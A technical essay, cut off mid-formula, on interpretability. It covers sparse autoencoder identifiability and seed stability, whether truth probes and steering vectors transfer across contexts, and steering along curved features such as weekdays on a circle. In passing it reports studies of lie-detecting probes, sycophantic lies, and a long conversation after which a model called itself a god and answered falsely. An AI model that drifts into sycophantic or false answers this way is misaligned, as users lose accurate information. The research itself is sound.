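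*From Directions to Regions* acknowledges that the meaningful object is the subspace, yet it also labels individual loadings. For each loading, annotators compared the 12 contexts with the largest factor values and the 12 with the smallest. They could answer that there was no pattern, but they rarely did. Training starts from random loadings, so another run might return different axes. Annotators may have found patterns so often because almost any direction in these subspaces looks meaningful at its ends. Rotating the loadings at random and labelling them again would test this.

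### Three clouds with the same second moments

Other properties of the data can determine axes where the covariance cannot. For example, three clouds of points $(a, b)$ in a plane can all have averages of 1 for $a^2$ and $b^2$ and 0 for $ab$.

- In the first, $a$ and $b$ are independent and Gaussian, so the cloud is round.
- In the second, $a$ and $b$ are independent and spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, so the cloud is a square.
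- In the third, half the points are at (1.41, 0) and half at (0, 1.41). Real features would vary in strength and spread the points along two rays.

The table gives the average of $|a| + |b|$, the quantity that many SAEs penalize:

| Cloud | Original axes | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Square | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| Two rays | 1.41 | 2.00 |

The density of the round cloud depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud therefore looks the same after any rotation, and no amount of data can determine its axes.

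Independent component analysis (ICA) can find the axes of the square by looking for axes along which the coordinates are statistically independent. The coordinates along the diagonals are uncorrelated but not independent, because a point at a corner has an extreme value on one diagonal and zero on the other. Only the original axes give independent coordinates, up to order and sign. ICA also needs the coordinates to be non-Gaussian, because the coordinates of the round Gaussian cloud are independent along every pair of perpendicular axes.

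For the two rays, sparsity picks out the original axes, because each point has one non-zero coordinate on those axes and two on almost any others. A few points with both features present would not change this result. Assuming that $a$ and $b$ are independent would be wrong, because $b$ has to be zero whenever $a$ is non-zero.

Assuming sparsity gives the wrong axes for the square. The sum of absolute coordinates is smaller on average when the axes lie along the diagonals, so a method that minimizes this sum would choose the diagonals. An evenly filled circle, the simplest irreducible feature, has no preferred axes under either assumption.

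### When sparse data determine a dictionary

Two kinds of uniqueness result support SAEs' reliance on sparsity. One, from Donoho and Elad (2003), assumes a known dictionary. As *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it, a single activation determines its code if the code is sparse enough and the atoms are distinct enough.

Hillar and Sommer's 2015 result applies when the dictionary is unknown. Suppose every set of $2k$ true atoms is linearly independent and there are enough vectors made from $k$ atoms each. Then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each of these vectors exactly from $k$ atoms must be the true one, up to order, sign and scale.

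The corner of a room shows why. With three independent atoms and two active at a time, the data lie in three planes, like the two walls and the floor. Suppose each plane contains four data points, no two of them on the same line through the origin. If another dictionary of three atoms fits the data, it also provides three planes, so at least two of the four points must share one of them. Two such points determine a plane through the origin, so the new plane is the same as the old one. The two dictionaries therefore have the same three planes, and twelve points are enough to identify the atoms as the lines where those planes meet.

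The same argument requires more than $k - 1$ times as many points in each subspace as there are possible subspaces, which is impossible in practice with $10^{146}$ supports. This is the worst case, and far fewer points are enough when the data are drawn at random. Not every support has to occur, but each atom has to appear in enough different supports that it is the only atom they all share.

The theorem also doesn't imply that training finds the dictionary. Choi and colleagues cite a guarantee for methods that alternately improve the codes and the dictionary, but it assumes, among other things, that the method starts close to the right answer.

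### Atoms that are always active together

Suppose atoms 1 and 2 always occur together. Every subspace in the data that contains one then contains the other, so intersecting these subspaces isolates the plane spanned by the two atoms but not the line along either one. Other pairs of directions in that plane reconstruct the same points with the same number of active latents, so sparsity does not determine which pair is right.

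Requiring non-negative latents narrows the choice of basis but can lead to the wrong one. Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular and both latents always lie between 1 and 2. All points lie between the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are 37 degrees apart. A TopK SAE could use the original atoms, these two directions or any pair in between. A penalty on the sum of the latents favours the narrowest pair, (2, 1) and (1, 2). For the point (1.5, 1.5), the latents sum to 3 with the original atoms but only 2.24 with the narrowest pair.

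If the two latents are independent and spread evenly over their range, the points fill a square. ICA would then find the original axes from the data, but the SAE relies on the wrong assumption to find them. With a curved feature, even ICA would fail, because the coordinates depend on each other as well as occurring together.

### Recovering subspaces without axes

Independent subspace analysis is a version of ICA that divides the coordinates into groups and requires independence only between groups. Under suitable conditions, chiefly that the groups are non-Gaussian and cannot be split into smaller independent parts, the data determine the subspaces but not the axes within them.

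Two independent circles in four dimensions can be written as $a_1^2 + a_2^2 = 2$ and $b_1^2 + b_2^2 = 2$. The correct grouping pairs $a_1$ with $a_2$ and $b_1$ with $b_2$, so the squared length in each plane is always 2. If we instead pair $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, the squared lengths vary but always add up to 4, so each determines the other and the groups are not independent. Rotating the axes within a circle's own plane changes neither length.

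Fel and colleagues present their block-sparse models as a modern form of independent subspace analysis, an idea from vision research. When applied to natural images, independent subspace analysis reproduced a property of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to a striped pattern regardless of its exact position. A point's distance from the origin of the subspace indicates that the pattern is present, and its angle gives the pattern's position.

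In its basic form, the method requires the subspaces' dimensions to sum to at most the dimension of the whole space, which rules out superposition. Block-sparse dictionaries remove this limit by assuming that few subspaces are active at once.

### Agreement between random seeds

SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn different dictionaries, which suggests that the data don't determine the atoms or that training doesn't find them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two such TopK SAEs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between its encoder directions and between its atoms. The shared fraction was 42 per cent for SAEs with about 32,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B.

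Among SAEs trained on Pythia with nine different seeds, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same latent. *PhysSAE* (2026) also reports low agreement, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.35, in networks trained to solve differential equations.

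Rotation freedom could cause such differences, but so could poor training. Choi and colleagues generated data from random one-dimensional features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. These atoms satisfy the uniqueness condition, but TopK SAEs still recovered them poorly when there were many. The average similarity between learned and true atoms fell from 0.98 with 3,072 atoms to 0.18 with 12,288.

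ConSDL replaces the encoder with a separate optimization for each activation. It recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real activations from vision and language models, its agreement between dictionaries was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six types of SAE. Much of the disagreement between seeds may therefore be unrelated to multidimensional features.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each latent reappears, mainly with 96 TopK SAEs for GPT2. They call a latent stable if a similar atom occurs in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it occurs in at most 5 per cent. The type of SAE makes a large difference:

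| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sum penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

For TopK, the unstable share rises from 5.3 per cent at an L0 of 32 to 11.8 per cent at 80. Longer training reduces it only to about 8 per cent.

They also found that the unstable atoms of different SAEs span similar subspaces, as rotation freedom would predict. But these subspaces have an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500, about 60 per cent of the activation space's dimensions. Similarity between such large subspaces is weak evidence for rotation inside pieces of two or three dimensions.

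In a cleaner, synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 atoms in a single plane of a 32-dimensional space. The atoms in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the atoms there violate the uniqueness condition. They do not claim that all instability in real networks has this cause.

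Similar atoms may also have different effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a latent's contribution in a vision model, then separately removed the contribution of its match from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the two changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

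At the layer where the removal takes place, the relative squared difference between the two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' values across inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. If $c = 0.7$, the result is at least 0.51, even for latents that are always active together in fixed proportion. This exceeds Li's limit of 0.25, so the usual threshold of 0.7 counts some pairs as shared even though one could not replace the other.

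### Are latents canonical units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). The seed studies are evidence against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

Inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE is complete. In one comparison on GPT2-Small, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller SAE's 768. Inserting such latents tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had missed some information altogether.

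"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an SAE's atoms can be broken down further by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atoms of the first. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in those atoms, using an average of four of its 2,304 meta-atoms for each. An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right atom out of five 73 per cent of the time.

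The decompositions are clearly better than chance, but they leave 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. An Einstein atom could also have its own component and merely lie close to the directions for scientists and German. The result is therefore stronger evidence that atoms are related than that they are compounds.

Leask and colleagues give an example of how sparsity can produce compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for each object. A larger SAE can use nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active for each object. Sparsity favours the nine atoms once the dictionary has room for them, even if colour and shape vary independently. The sparsest basis thus depends on the width of the SAE, and Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width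 to suit the task.

### Tying atoms to the data

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tries to make dictionaries more stable by restricting where atoms can lie. Each atom must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. To make this practical, the paper replaces the data with 32,000 K-means centroids. A relaxed version lets each atom deviate slightly from its average.

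Stability here is the average cosine between matched atoms from different runs. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, it was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for a relaxed archetypal SAE. Both explained about 89 per cent of the variance.

Part of this gain may come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at the centroid with the same index, so runs that share a set of centroids begin with identical dictionaries. Li reports that Brzozowski and Chung attribute the high stability to this starting point and to how researchers measure stability.

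A stable dictionary can also be wrong. Principal components would be almost perfectly stable, but they would still mix features whenever the directions of greatest variance differed from the directions of the features. Better evidence comes from tests on images whose contents are known. Fel, Lubana and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each type of object. In DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent for the TopK SAE.

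### Axes that later layers use

Even if the activations have no preferred axes, the network's later computation may use particular ones. In the round Gaussian cloud, for example, one later neuron might compute $\max(0, a - 1)$ and another $\max(0, b - 1)$. Removing $a$ would then affect only the first neuron, but removing a diagonal coordinate would affect both. In that case it makes sense to treat $a$ and $b$ as separate features, although nobody could identify their axes from the activations alone.

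This doesn't always produce a basis. If a third neuron reads $a + b$, three directions matter in a two-dimensional space. If later layers use only an angle, as they seem to for weekdays, no axis matters more than another.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared atoms with the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses to detect each class. In one vision transformer, with 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class direction and its most similar atom was 0.29 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Even a correct dictionary can score below 1, however. If two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), a readout that responds to the first but not the second must point along (0.71, −0.71), so its cosine similarity with the first feature's atom is only 0.71.

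SAEs can also learn from the network's output. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) takes this approach and reports that training runs with different random seeds perform similarly, but this does not establish that their atoms match.

If this reply is right, a latent's name should describe what changes when one removes or adds it. Examples of text that activates the latent would not be enough to name it. The name would also depend on which layers read the latent, since another layer might use different axes in the same subspace.

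### Naming the subspace instead

The other reply is that researchers don't need to choose axes within a block. Fel and colleagues point out that any rotated set of axes can describe the same points in a block, so their models select blocks only by the length of the vector in each one. On this view, a researcher should name the whole subspace "day of the week", not its individual latents, and describe positions in it by landmarks, such as the average activations for Monday and Tuesday. Comparisons between seeds should then match subspaces. These can also differ between seeds, because block-sparse dictionaries split some features in one run and not in another.

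This suits a circle, but it could hide real distinctions when a block contains several features. If colour and shape share a block but the network can change one without the other, "colour and shape" is a poor name for the block. To find such cases, one can rotate the axes within a block and check whether the coordinates ever become independent or are rarely active together. If they do, the axes may need separate names. In a round Gaussian block, the coordinates are independent at every rotation, so only interventions on the network could show which axes, if any, to name.

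## Whether a direction means the same thing everywhere

Interventions may show which axis a network uses for one set of prompts, but the same axis could play another role elsewhere. Researchers usually give an SAE atom one label for all text, and they do the same for the direction that a linear probe learns. Three different claims could justify this:

- Read-out: a concept's value can be read from one direction in every context.
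- Effect: adding the direction to an activation changes the output in the same way in every context.
- Use: the network itself treats position along the direction as one variable.

### How the claims come apart

Suppose that one direction stores how true a statement is, as a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Another stores $m$, which is 1 if the user has asked for reversed answers and 0 otherwise. Two later neurons set the tendency to answer "yes":

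$$y = \max(0, a - m) - \max(0, a + m - 1).$$

If $m = 0$, then $y = a$, and if $m = 1$, then $y = -a$. The direction for $a$ reads out truth in both cases, and the network uses $a$ as a single variable. But adding the direction makes "yes" more likely in one case and less likely in the other, so the claim that it has the same effect everywhere fails.

The use claim can also fail by itself. A network might keep one variable for the truth of geographical statements and another for the truth of arithmetical ones, each zero when the statement is about the other subject. Their sum indicates truth for both subjects, even if no later neuron computes that sum.

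*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which read-out works but steering does not. In Llama-3.3-70B, a direction trained on many kinds of true and false statements classified each kind with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00. To test steering, the researchers extracted a general direction and domain-specific directions from Llama-3.1-8B, and added a fixed multiple of each while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

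These effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 and 7 per cent. The general direction also came partly from examples of sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, but the test contained only factual questions. A probe's direction can also differ from the direction along which the network writes the concept. In the earlier example, with features along (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), adding the first feature's readout vector, (0.71, −0.71), adds 1.41 units of that feature and removes one unit of the second. The general direction could therefore steer badly even if the network wrote truth along a single direction. Steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false statements would help check this.

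### The argument for global directions

One can set out the argument in three premises.

1. Later layers read the residual stream through fixed linear maps. A neuron's input is $w \cdot x + b$, with the same weights $w$ for every token, apart from a step that rescales the activation first.
2. Many later neurons may need the same concept. If it always lies along one direction, each can read it with one set of weights. If the direction varied with context, each would need several sets and a way to choose between them.
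3. Probes and steering vectors found on some inputs also work on others.

The first premise is true by design, but it fixes only what a neuron receives. The two neurons above read $a$ and $m$ through fixed weights, and the effect of $a$ still reverses. The second premise gives a reason to expect global directions without guaranteeing them. A reply to Smith's *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly argues that directions are most likely where one layer has to both combine several concepts and make decisions about them, because a flat decision boundary has one perpendicular direction. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is an empirical claim.

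### The polytope lens

A flat boundary separates the inputs that turn a ReLU neuron on from those that turn it off. The boundaries of neurons in later layers divide an activation space into many regions, called polytopes. Within a polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. In the example above, the map from $a$ to $y$ has slope 1 where $m = 0$ and −1 where $m = 1$.

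In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argue that directions are therefore only locally valid. They label each polytope with a spline code, a list with a one for each neuron that is on and a zero for each that is off. Adjacent polytopes differ in one neuron and usually have similar maps, so the effect of a direction should change gradually across polytopes rather than abruptly at every boundary. The division into polytopes is exact for ReLU networks without attention. In transformers, smooth activation functions blur the boundaries, and attention makes the effect of one activation depend on others.

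In tests on the image classifier InceptionV1, polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and this difference appeared only with training. In GPT2-Small, groups of similar spline codes had recognizable themes. But nearby activations tend to have related meanings under almost any account of representation, so these themes do not show that a direction changes its meaning from group to group.

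A more direct test favoured global directions. Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT2-Small, compared them with the groups of spline codes, and found that the directions they examined mostly kept a single meaning across groups. If polytopes limit where a direction keeps its meaning, scaling an activation should change the predicted class where polytope boundaries are dense. This prediction only partly held, because the class often changed at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the approach is worth its complexity.

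The shape of the data gives two further arguments that a direction's meaning is local. First, the direction of a small step changes along a curved feature, which Zaher and colleagues try to measure as tangent variation. When days are arranged on a circle, for example, the step from one day to the next points the opposite way on the opposite side. Second, in the mixtures that *From Directions to Regions* uses, each region has its own main directions of variation. Both arguments count against a global direction for "later" more than against global read-out, because projecting onto a fixed axis still gives $\cos\theta$ at every point on a circle centred on the origin.

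### Probes across domains

To test transfer, researchers train a probe in one domain and apply it unchanged in another. Many report the AUROC, which for a truth probe is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Chance performance is 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

Some probes transfer well. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe for causal direction, trained on 160 questions about everyday things, was right on 84 to 91 per cent of questions about invented things. *Rift* (2026) reports a perfect AUROC for detecting lies across geography, science and history, but it used only 12 facts per domain and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the probe may have learned surface structure.

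Whether a probe transfers to a new dataset can depend on its training data. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tested probes that predict how much text a model still has to write. Probes trained on natural text beat a simple baseline for the new dataset in 29 of 44 transfers, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on synthetic text. A failed transfer may mean that the training examples were too narrow.

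Results on whether truth probes transfer are mixed. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on any of five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, transferred well to the others, but their AUROC on sycophantic lies was only about 0.55. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on the question set TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, another question set, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99. Training on several datasets improved transfer to two other question sets by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points in GPT-2 models.

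Ying and colleagues also trained a probe jointly across domains, and it did well in every one. They conclude that poor transfer between two domains does not rule out a general direction. This is right about what can be read out, but a combined probe may be adding up several local variables, as in the example of geography and arithmetic. They also found five mutually perpendicular directions that each classified all domains well, which makes it harder to identify any one of them with a single variable in the network.

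### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare probes by the angle between their weight vectors, which can mislead. Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and data with a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.001 along the second. The cosine is −0.92, which suggests nearly opposite meanings. But the second axis hardly affects either score. Ying and colleagues correct for this with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

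$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

In the example this gives 0.95. Across pairs of datasets, the corrected cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the corrected cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores match those of a good probe will also classify well. A small ordinary cosine, such as the 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions, is weak evidence that two directions have different meanings.

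### A reversed probe or a wrong label

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports results from truth probes trained at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar statements from layer 4 on. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, while those from the middle layers transferred well.

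The early probe may well have one constant meaning that is wrongly called "truth". If it detects whether the city and the country belong together, it gives the right answer for plain statements and the wrong one for negated statements. Poulis and colleagues' analysis fits this account. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that does not reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the direction that does not reverse dominated.

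*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) revisits a test that shows a similar reversal. Marks and Tegmark trained a truth probe on sentences saying that one number is larger than another, then applied it to sentences with "smaller". The probe was right 7 per cent of the time in Llama 2 13B and 55 per cent in Llama 2 70B. A classifier that saw only the wording scored zero. The difference between the two models is consistent with a suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

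Relabelling cannot explain every failure so easily. Poulis and colleagues also compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions under the two prompts were almost perpendicular. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide, but transfer between the prompts also dropped sharply at some layers. Probes also transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The harder statements were also longer by construction, so length may have contributed.

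### Steering vectors across prompts

A steering vector can work on average and still fail for many inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) trained vectors with several types of prompt and tested each on 500 samples per dataset. Every type of vector moved the average output in the intended direction, but 29 to 43 per cent of samples moved the opposite way. If the effects were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be roughly two to six times their average, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on a single prompt. On the six least steerable datasets, about half of the samples moved the opposite way.

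This is strong evidence that these vectors don't have a uniform effect, but weaker evidence against a global feature, because the vector may be a poor estimate of the feature's direction. The same study found that steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative training activations pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists other possible causes, such as entanglement with other features, samples that need different steering strengths, and a geometry that changes with context, but only the last implies that a direction's meaning is local.

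### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Negated statements and new datasets differ from the training data in many ways. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) changes only the text before the questions. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to general yes-or-no questions. Then they inserted a prewritten conversation before the questions and applied the probe to the model's activations.

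In a first test, the user announced an "opposite day" and asked for false answers. The probe's scores reversed within a few turns, so the probe might have been tracking the expected answer instead of the factual one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction robust to this prompt.

They then used two longer conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The read-out stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

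Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the direction might keep one meaning, such as "true according to the current role". Two results support this label. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the read-out switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories, which do not give the model a role, changed the read-out much less. It is harder to explain why, after the model criticized its own statements about chakras, the read-out for those questions partly recovered while the separation for general facts became weaker. A new label is only worth adopting if it predicts such cases in advance, since otherwise one could claim that any direction has a constant meaning by relabeling it after each result.

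The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers tested this with a different direction, taken just before the answer, which made the model say "yes" more often in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, steering with this direction made "yes" less likely, but after the conversation about consciousness it worked much as before. The evidence comes from a small number of conversations, and the read-out changed little in the smallest model tested, which has 4 billion parameters. Still, the results show that a probe validated on short prompts can be wrong in a long conversation.

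### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, such as replacing a latent for dogs with latents for breeds. In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, a latent for a general property fails to activate in some cases because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with "m" may not activate on "Monday".

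On the local view, this shows that a general concept is a collection of specific ones. On the opposing view, the network has a global direction that the SAE fails to capture. A small calculation supports the opposing view for absorption. Suppose the network adds a unit vector $d_1$ for every word starting with "m" and a perpendicular unit vector $d_2$ for "Monday". An SAE with atoms $d_1$ and $d_2$ needs two latents, each with activation 1, to represent "Monday". If the atom $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$ replaces $d_2$, one latent with activation 1.41 is enough. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for an SAE whose "m" latent doesn't activate on "Monday", even though a probe along $d_1$ gives 1 for every word starting with "m", including "Monday".

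Absorption is thus evidence about the SAE, and it is evidence about the network only if a probe trained on all words fails on the same exceptions. Splitting is harder to interpret because it can come from the same pressure for sparsity, from tiling a curved feature, or from latents that match variables the network uses separately. The better steering with domain-specific truth directions would suggest that the narrower latents may match such variables. One could test this by removing the breed latents one at a time and checking whether each removal degrades the network's answers about that breed only or about dogs in general.

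### The strong feature hypothesis

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith questions the assumption behind both readings, that a network's computation consists of directions with fixed, nameable meanings. He accepts that networks represent some concepts linearly, but not that they represent all concepts this way.

He argues that a direction's meaning is how the network uses it, and that this use may vary. In small Pythia models, he found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But the text that activated them most across the whole dataset suggested narrower roles. He also points out that a variable that counts the steps of an internal procedure, for example, may have no meaning in terms of the input.

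His other main argument, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that some knowledge is tacit, meaning that no explicit representation holds it. After searching 200 moves ahead, a chess program can prefer one move to another without having any variable that represents the reason. Similarly, an atom for Arabic text does not explain how the network recognizes Arabic. If understanding always required another explicit representation, the explanation would never end.

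One reader doubted that any current method could distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose features humans cannot interpret. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that does not fit the model of separate directions would count against the hypothesis, and he cited the circular features that Engels and colleagues found. Another reader asked whether a transformer's non-linear layers were already such a structure. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading, but noted that the hypothesis treats these layers as approximate operations on directions, with the remainder acting like noise.

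A reader who had tested steering vectors on many concepts took their frequent failure as a sign that networks do not represent those concepts linearly. That inference is weak, because a concept can be readable in every context even if its effects vary. Smith, however, thought the best reason to believe in linear features was the many robust linear directions researchers had found, such as one for refusing requests. Reviewing the essay later, he wrote that he should have called the hypothesis wrong outright. He still considered a weaker version more defensible, in which directions are the network's main internal format but need not have meanings that people can name.

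Smith's argument about tacit knowledge is a convincing objection to the claim that a complete list of features would explain a network. But it doesn't show that any particular direction changes meaning, so researchers have to settle that question separately for each concept.

### What would settle the question for one concept

To test a truth direction, for example, a researcher would need labelled examples from many contexts, including negated statements and role play, where rival interpretations of the direction would lead to different labels. Read-out is global if a direction fitted in some contexts predicts the labels in other contexts about as well as directions fitted in those contexts. The effect is global if adding the same vector at the same strength changes the output by a similar amount, and with the same sign, in each context.

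To test whether the network uses the direction as the same variable in different contexts, researchers can take a true statement from an ordinary prompt and a false one from a role play, and swap only their positions along the direction. If the network uses one variable, every later behaviour that depends on truth should change accordingly, and as reliably as when both statements come from the same context. If swaps succeed within contexts but fail between them, the network has several local variables. A swap can succeed even when adding the direction has opposite effects in the two contexts. In the example with two neurons, moving $a = 1$ from an ordinary prompt into a reversed one gives $y = -1$, which is the correct reversed answer to a true statement.

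## Steering and probing along curved features

Adding a vector to an activation moves it in a straight line. If a feature is curved, most of that line lies off the feature, in a part of activation space that ordinary text may never produce.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between two days that are $n$ steps apart has radius $\cos(\pi n/7)$. This is 0.90 for neighbours, 0.62 for days two apart and 0.22 for days three apart. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday therefore points in the correct direction, between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its length is less than a quarter of the radius of the circle.

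Using one fixed vector for "a day later" causes larger errors. If we take the vector from Monday to Tuesday and add it to Thursday, the result has a radius of 1.76 and lies 18 degrees from Thursday in the direction of Wednesday, not Friday.

The effect on later layers depends on how they read the circle. Suppose the network scores each day by its dot product with the activation, multiplies the scores by 5 and converts them to probabilities with a softmax. Halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday on the circle, those two days get 48 per cent each. At the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday are still the most likely answers, but the network is less certain. It gives them 29 per cent each, and gives Monday and Thursday 14 per cent each.

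Leaving the circle can do more damage when later layers apply thresholds. Suppose each day has a ReLU neuron that is active only when the dot product with that day exceeds 0.8. On the circle, the neuron responds to anything within 37 degrees of its day. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday, the largest dot product is 0.20, so none of the seven neurons is active. Later layers then receive the same signal as if the text had mentioned no day, and the network may predict an unrelated word. Leaving the circle does no harm if later layers use only the angle.

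Real day vectors also differ in directions outside the plane. In the extreme case of seven perpendicular vectors, a straight path from Monday to Thursday lowers Monday's score and raises Thursday's without raising Tuesday's or Wednesday's, so the output would switch directly from Monday to Thursday.

### Four ways to stay on the curve

The simplest method goes through the class centroids, which are the average activations $c_j$ for each value of the concept. Between neighbouring values the path is

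$$\pi(s) = (1-s)\,c_j + s\,c_{j+1}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

For the seven days, the radius along this path never drops below 0.90, and a smooth curve through the centroids can remove most of the remaining dip. To preserve the rest of the activation, one can replace only its component in the subspace where the centroids vary. If $P$ projects onto that subspace, the update is $x \mapsto (I-P)\,x + P\,\pi(s)$.

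A rotation suits circular features. Let the two columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the circle, $m$ its centre and $R_\varphi$ the rotation by an angle $\varphi$. The update is

$$x \mapsto x + U(R_\varphi - I)\,U^\top (x - m).$$

Rotating an activation within the plane preserves its distance from the centre, which may represent intensity, and everything outside the plane. Rotating by the same angle moves any day to the next. But a single rotation does not follow bends outside the plane. In the earlier four-seasons example, a quarter turn takes winter from (0.71, 0, 0.22) to (0, 0.71, 0.22), but spring is at (0, 0.71, −0.22). To reach the next season, the third coordinate must also change sign at each quarter turn.

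Short steps along local tangents need no global shape. At each point, one estimates a unit vector $\tau(x)$ along the curve from nearby activations and moves a small distance $\eta$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \eta\,\tau(x_n).$$

Each step moves the activation outwards and adds $\eta^2$ to its squared radius. Ten steps with the same total length as the arc from Monday to Thursday end at a radius of 1.31 and an angle of 133 degrees, short of Thursday's 154. With a hundred steps, the final radius is only 1.04. Projecting back onto a local model of the activations after each step would reduce the drift. Estimating the tangents doesn't require labels, but where activations vary in several directions, labels or interventions are needed to identify which direction belongs to the concept.

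The fourth method measures distance by how much the model's output changes. Let $F(x)$ contain the square roots of the output probabilities and $J$ the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the activation. To change $F$ by a small amount $\Delta$, one can take the step

$$x \mapsto x + (J^\top J + \varepsilon I)^{-1} J^\top \Delta,$$

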